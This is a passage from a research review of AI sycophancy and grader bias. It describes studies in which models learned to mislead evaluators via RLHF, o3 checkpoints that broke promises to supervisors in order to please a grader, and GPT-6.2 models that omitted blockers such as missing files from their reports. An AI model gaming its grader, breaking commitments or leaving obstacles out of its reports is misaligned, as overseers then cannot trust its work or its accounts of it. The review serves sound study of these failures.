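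*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examines the code and finds a different explanation for much of this. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the program cut them to fewer than 500 during training. By GPT-4o's judgment, 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have recognized correct answers.

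They repeated the training for the version with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full passages. They also used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from restoring the missing text. They did not repeat the programming experiment, where the program had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

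Wen and colleagues stand by their claim in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique. They argue that training software commonly cuts off long texts, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

The critique is convincing about ordinary RLHF, because a competent developer would notice that the model couldn't see the text it was being asked about, and the original paper presented its methods as standard practice. But the experiment still shows that training can reward persuasiveness when neither the model nor the grader has access to the truth. The human evaluators were persuaded too, even though they had the passages. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study, so it is unknown whether their more accurate model would also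 be more convincing when wrong.

### Learning the bias or learning to please the grader

A model that agrees with users after training may have acquired a fixed habit of agreeing. Or it may have learned to do whatever it believes its grader rewards, like the worker in Prendergast's model who reports what the boss already thinks. Both produce the same behavior as long as the grader rewards agreement, so we can't distinguish them by watching the model during training.

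The difference affects how well better labelers would fix the problem. If a developer switches to labelers who reward corrections, a model with a fixed habit of agreeing with users should gradually lose it. A model that aims to please its grader will also start correcting people, but only where it expects the grader to like corrections. It may go back to agreeing with users when it believes that nobody is checking or that the grader has changed.

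To separate the two, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues changed a model's beliefs about its grader and observed whether its behavior changed too (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). They further trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another, while the second copy learned the reverse. If the model is optimizing for the grader's approval, the two copies should write code in opposite styles, each following the preference it learned for the grader.

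The documents had to give the grader and the users conflicting preferences. In earlier trials, the researchers described only one party's preferences, and models often assumed that the others wanted the same thing. A model that followed the grader might then have been trying to help the user.

The researchers applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points during one training run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so these versions differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more strongly, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, behavior changed little during training, so it is unlikely that later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents.

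They also tested honesty by having the model promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, when breaking the promise would let it complete its task. In one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy, the documents said the opposite.

| Version of the model | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty |
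|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain the second row, because the late version dropped the habit when it believed the grader valued honesty. Loyalty to OpenAI's leadership would have produced the opposite result. Before it had read any of the documents, the late version also broke its promise almost as often as in the 87% case, which suggests it already behaved as if finishing was what counted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar difference between the early and late versions.

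Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified whom each model was trained to please, but on three of four tests it did not clearly show that the user-pleasing model preferred users to the grader. They also tested two models that had learned to cheat on programming tests when other researchers trained them. On a simple choice of coding style, that training raised the average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

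This is good evidence that training can teach a model to follow its grader, but only indirect evidence about labelers. The graders were automatic, nearly all the tasks involved programming, and the o3 results come from a single training run. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on simple habits for satisfying users in ordinary conversation and reason about graders mainly in tasks that resemble its training. If so, sycophancy in conversation could be a habit learned from labels, even in a model that optimizes for its graders' approval in other tasks.

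Their method could test this by teaching one copy of a chatbot that graders reward agreement while users want to hear when they are wrong, and teaching another copy the opposite. If both copies agreed with false beliefs equally often, a fixed habit would be the better explanation. If the copy taught that graders reward agreement agreed more often, correcting the labels might not be enough.

In the Chinese civil service experiment, not telling graduates who would evaluate them removed a similar effect, so developers might try varying their graders unpredictably. But a model could respond by getting better at recognizing each grader. The graduates could not identify their evaluator because they had not yet been told who it was.

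### What newer models leave out

Newer models also show signs of attention to graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's May 2026 tests of Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. Awareness of a grader doesn't establish that the model was trying to please it.

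Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is a commentator's first impression, based on using the model and on other people's reactions, not a measurement.

The alignment chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes tests of whether a model admits that something went wrong with its own work, a problem closely related to sycophancy. The tests cover deception about code and about a broken search tool. The chapter has no separate heading for sycophancy, though OpenAI may measure it under another name. These tests can't replace a sycophancy score, because a model could be honest about a broken tool and still tell users that their business plans are excellent.

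OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) has a separate section on "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's announcement of the new models, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that they scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

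The omissions resemble the MUM effect in people, but their cause is not established. Graders may have given higher scores to reports that sounded complete, especially if they couldn't see that a file was missing. The models may also have treated the obstacle as a detail that didn't belong in a short summary. Instructions help, which suggests that the models can often report an obstacle when asked, but this fits both explanations. Comparing the training scores of similar reports that did and didn't mention the obstacle would show whether graders rewarded the omission.

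## Do AI graders show the same rating biases?

Language models now do much of the judging that labelers used to do. Developers use these AI graders to score other models in tests and to pick the better answers for training. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) used an AI grader to compare pairs of answers from a small model. The researchers kept the 307 of 382 pairs on which the grader gave the same verdict twice, and trained the small model on verdicts from that set, without a reward model.

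A grader's biases can pass into the model trained on its preferences. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences with one whose training labels favored the answer from the larger of two models. The model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer, probably because AI graders tend to favor length.

An AI grader has no salary to protect and doesn't have to face colleagues it has rated, so most of a supervisor's motives for leniency don't apply to it. Its ratings can still be biased, and when one grader judges millions of answers, its errors don't average out as the differences between many labelers partly do.

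### Twelve graders, the same essays

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, set the main hypotheses before having 12 models score student essays three times each. Of the 2,377 essays, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, scored from 0 to 1,000, and 1,400 were in English. The table shows seven of the graders.

| Grader | Portuguese: points above or below human scores | Portuguese: correlation with human scores | English: difference from human scores, as a share of the scale |
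|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | −19% |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | −12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | −21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | −22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | −18% |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | −22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | −18% |

On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 was the only lenient grader and Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe, with average scores 219 points apart. All 12 graders' scores had correlations between .47 and .56 with the human scores. A constant shift in scores doesn't change a correlation, so a developer who chose a grader by its correlation wouldn't learn how harsh it was.

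The human scores came from practice websites that don't identify their raters, and those raters may have been lenient. Lenience would make each grader look more severe than it is, but it wouldn't change the 219-point gap between graders.

The English essays had a better standard for comparison because two trained people had scored each one. Their average scores differed by only about 1% of the scale. All 11 AI graders of these essays, including Llama 3.3, were more severe than the people. Rewording the instructions also considerably changed the order of the graders by severity in English, though not in Portuguese. A grader's severity therefore depends on the task and the instructions as well as on the model.

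Upgrading a grader can change its severity too. Sonnet 4.6 scored the Portuguese essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, so a school that switched versions might conclude that its students' writing had become much worse. Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite did. The other three upgrades changed scores by between −71 and +45 points. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

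Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that the AI graders showed more halo than trained people did, but the models rated Portuguese essays and the people rated English ones. When both rated the same English essays on the same criteria, one of the two human raters showed at least as much halo as every AI grader. Sunkavalli considers the question open because this check came after the first result and the estimates are sensitive to the method. Asking for each score separately instead of all at once roughly halved the halo in six of the cheaper models.

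### What human-scored essays can repair

If people score a sample of the essays, a school can subtract the grader's average error from all its scores. With 100 such anchor essays, this reduced the graders' typical error on the Portuguese essays from 191 points to 160. With ten, it reduced the error to 167. Anchoring each version separately also removed the false 133-point decline, apart from a random error of a few points.

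The remaining error matters when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1%. After anchoring on 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. As with supervisors' ratings, subtracting the average error can't correct errors that vary from case to case.

Averaging several scores from the same grader for each essay made the results more consistent, but they remained wrong in the same direction.

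### Are AI graders lenient?

Other studies find that severity varies by model. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compared three models with instructors on 3,041 student answers. DeepSeek's grades averaged 0.55 points lower than the instructors', Qwen's 1.28 points higher, and Gemini's almost the same. In *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025), an AI grader scored finance essays 5.6 points lower on average than a certified human grader did.

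In scientific peer review, AI scores look more like the lenient appraisals described in earlier sections. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports average scores of 7.3 from GPT and 6.1 from Claude, against 4.3 from human reviewers. The AI scores also predicted acceptance less accurately. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted one had the higher human score about 82% of the time and the higher AI score about 71% of the time. But this comparison favors the human reviewers, because conferences normally use human scores to decide which papers to accept.

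Changing the instructions can turn a lenient AI reviewer into a severe one. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) had five models review 120 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Under a standard prompt, all five gave average scores 0.4 to 2.9 points higher than the human reviewers' average. Under a strict prompt, three scored the papers lower than the human reviewers did, one scored them about the same, and one still scored them 1.7 points higher.

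Strict instructions can also make AI graders unreliable. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) told 17 open models to grade computer science exams strictly. Fourteen became very inaccurate, and three of those stopped grading altogether. Two sentences about withholding credit, such as "never give partial credit", caused the problem, rather than the stern tone. Further training on about 3,900 graded examples almost eliminated it in five small models.

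### Accepting bad work

A grader's average score can hide how it treats poor work. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models check AI-written feedback on 366 faulty programs by high school students. Most of the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

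The graders may have accepted invalid comments because they were reluctant to criticize or because they missed the mistakes. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so even a careful judge who knew this would accept most doubtful ones. Asking the graders to list any errors before giving a verdict would help show whether they accept comments despite finding errors, which would be leniency, or fail to find the errors at all.

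*UDHRBench* (2026) found a similar imbalance when models judged whether answers respected human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar, an Arabic-language model, missed violations more often than they wrongly reported them, while ChatGPT did not show this pattern. Fanar's safety filter also often refused to judge answers that violated human rights. These refusals leave the worst answers unrated, as when a supervisor skips the review of a poor performer.

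A grader that accepts too much bad work also understates the differences between good and bad models. Suppose it accepts 96% of valid comments and 75% of invalid ones. It will then accept 93.9% of all comments from a model whose comments are 90% valid, and 85.5% from a model whose comments are 50% valid. The 40-point difference in quality becomes an 8.4-point difference in acceptance rates.

A developer who knows both acceptance rates can use them to calculate the true quality, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes. In this example, though, the correction multiplies any error in the measured acceptance rate by almost five. Jain and colleagues used a related method, with human verdicts on five models' comments. Their largest error in estimating a model's share of valid comments was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 17.6 for the worst single grader.

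Adding graders helped much less. A majority vote of the 14 models rejected only 19% of invalid comments, because the models tended to miss the same ones. Rejecting a comment whenever at least four models voted against it raised the share to 31%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between votes on panels of Qwen3 graders. At a correlation of 0.95, nine votes provide barely more information than one.

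### Scores that avoid the ends of the scale

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, tested compression on a medical task. Doctors sometimes ask patients to draw a clock, because a badly distorted drawing can be a sign of cognitive impairment. The researchers gave four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 597 drawings, divided almost equally among scores from 0 to 5. The models tended to give a 1 to drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to drawings that deserved a 5. Providing five scored examples at each level did not eliminate the problem in GPT-5.

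Some of this would happen with any imperfect grader. A drawing that deserves a 0 can only be scored correctly or too high, and an uncertain grader should avoid extreme scores. But image models trained on tens of thousands of scored drawings used the whole scale about as often as people did, and the best one was more accurate than GPT-5. So the drawings contained enough evidence for a grader to use the ends of the scale more often.

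Luck in the human scores may explain some of the severe compression that AI graders seemed to show on Sunkavalli's Portuguese essays. The AI graders scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human scores and the strongest fifth 216 points below them. But the weakest fifth includes essays that people happened to score too low, and a grader that scored those essays correctly would appear to be inflating them.

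For the English essays, Sunkavalli avoided this problem by sorting the essays by one person's scores and comparing the AI graders' scores with the other person's. Compression remained in two of the four sets of essays, was absent in another, and was reversed in the last, where the AI graders exaggerated the differences between essays. Subtracting the same number from every score will not fix compression.

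### Do models and people struggle with the same work?

A developer who knows which cases are hard for AI graders could send those cases to people. Cong and colleagues looked for such cases by having 17 small open models score the same news summaries as their human raters. They fitted the many-facet Rasch model, which accounts for differences in rater severity and summary quality, separately to the human and AI ratings. They counted a summary as hard to judge on a criterion if its ratings were still far from the Rasch model's predictions.

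The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when Cong and colleagues used only the three human experts and the seven largest models. But the groups largely disagreed about which cases were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.09 in both comparisons.

| Criterion | Hard cases for people | Hard cases for models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (whether the article supports the summary) | 51% | 75% |
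| Coherence | 57% | 35% |
| Relevance | 43% | 42% |
| Fluency | 49% | 49% |

Each group's cutoff was its own median, so the table shows where each group had the most trouble, not which group was better. The models had the most trouble with consistency, which requires checking a summary against its source, so people would be most useful there. It is harder to predict which individual cases are easy for people and hard for models, and features such as the text's length or number of digits helped only modestly.

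The study doesn't show whether the models were more lenient than the people, because it measured severity only within each group.

### Do models prefer their own work?

An AI grader shows favoritism if it rates its own answers above equally good answers from others. How often it chooses its own answers is a poor measure of this, because they may deserve to win. In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time. Three other models together chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers. A comparison with Llama alone might have suggested the opposite, because Llama chose Qwen's answers only 50% of the time.

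Comparisons with outside graders still find self-preference in many models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models each ranked answers to medical questions, including their own, and every model ranked its own answer higher than the outside graders did. Models also favored answers from their own family by about the same amount. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) used human labels and six unrelated models as the standard in seven languages, and found self-preference in most pairs of related models.

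Some apparent self-preference may come from ignorance. A model that gets a question wrong will often make the same mistake when it grades the answer, much as a labeler who shares a misconception will choose the answer that repeats it. To account for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a grader chooses its own wrong answer with how often it chooses another model's equally poor one, and counts only the excess as favoritism.

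### Familiar text or recognized authorship

One proposed explanation for self-preference is that graders favor text they find predictable, and a model's own text is usually very predictable to it. Style does affect self-preference. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, Llama 3.1 8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 percentage points to 7.2.

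But predictability doesn't fully explain self-preference. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' own answers with others that were about equally predictable to them. On the most predictable answers, self-preference remained clear in programming tasks (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no self-preference) but almost disappeared in medical tasks (1.03). Self-preference was stronger for answers that the grader identified as its own.

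Evidence on whether AI graders favor their own work is mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after accounting for the work's quality and each grader's severity. But authorship labels changed the scores of identical work. In one comparison, graders gave their own work an average of 5.16 when the label correctly named them as the author and 4.60 when it named another model. In the medical study, however, revealing who wrote each answer reduced self-preference by about 8%. Hiding names is a sensible precaution, but it would not have removed the bias in that study.

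It is also unclear whether more capable models are less biased. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the excess was 41.7 points for a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a later study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which more capable models were no less biased, and sometimes more biased. Larger models may judge quality better, which reduces the bias, but they may also recognize their own writing better, which could increase it.

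### Do human preference labels cause these biases?

Chen and colleagues compared models' self-preference before and after post-training, the stages that turn a model that only continues text into an assistant. Llama 3.1 8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 25.6 points before post-training to 0.2 points after it. If human labels taught models to favor their own work, this preference should have grown during training on those labels. The labels also can't have caused the original bias, because it was present before the model was trained on them.

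The size of the drop is less reliable because models are poor graders before post-training. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), such models picked the first option listed on at least 94.9% of questions. Chen and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, but if a model responds mainly to the order, its choices provide little evidence of which answer it rates higher. Post-training also includes more than preference training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

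Developers build reward models from existing language models. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favor answers from the model they were built from, whichever preference dataset their developers used. Reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, an openly documented family of models, also favored Tulu's answers more.

There appears to be no published comparison of the same model's leniency and compression just before and just after preference training. The indirect evidence doesn't suggest that AI graders simply copy people's leniency. Most of Sunkavalli's graders were severe, and upgrades raised scores in some cases and lowered them in others. The AI graders in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study chose sycophantic answers far more often than people did, so they were not just copying those people's choices, though training could have exaggerated a weaker human preference.

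A direct test would compare two versions of an open model, one saved after it was trained to follow instructions and the other after preference training. Both would grade the same human-scored work, including some that was clearly bad. If preference training causes leniency, the later version should accept more of the bad work without getting better at recognizing good work. The test need not be expensive, since Sunkavalli's entire audit cost about $460 in model fees.
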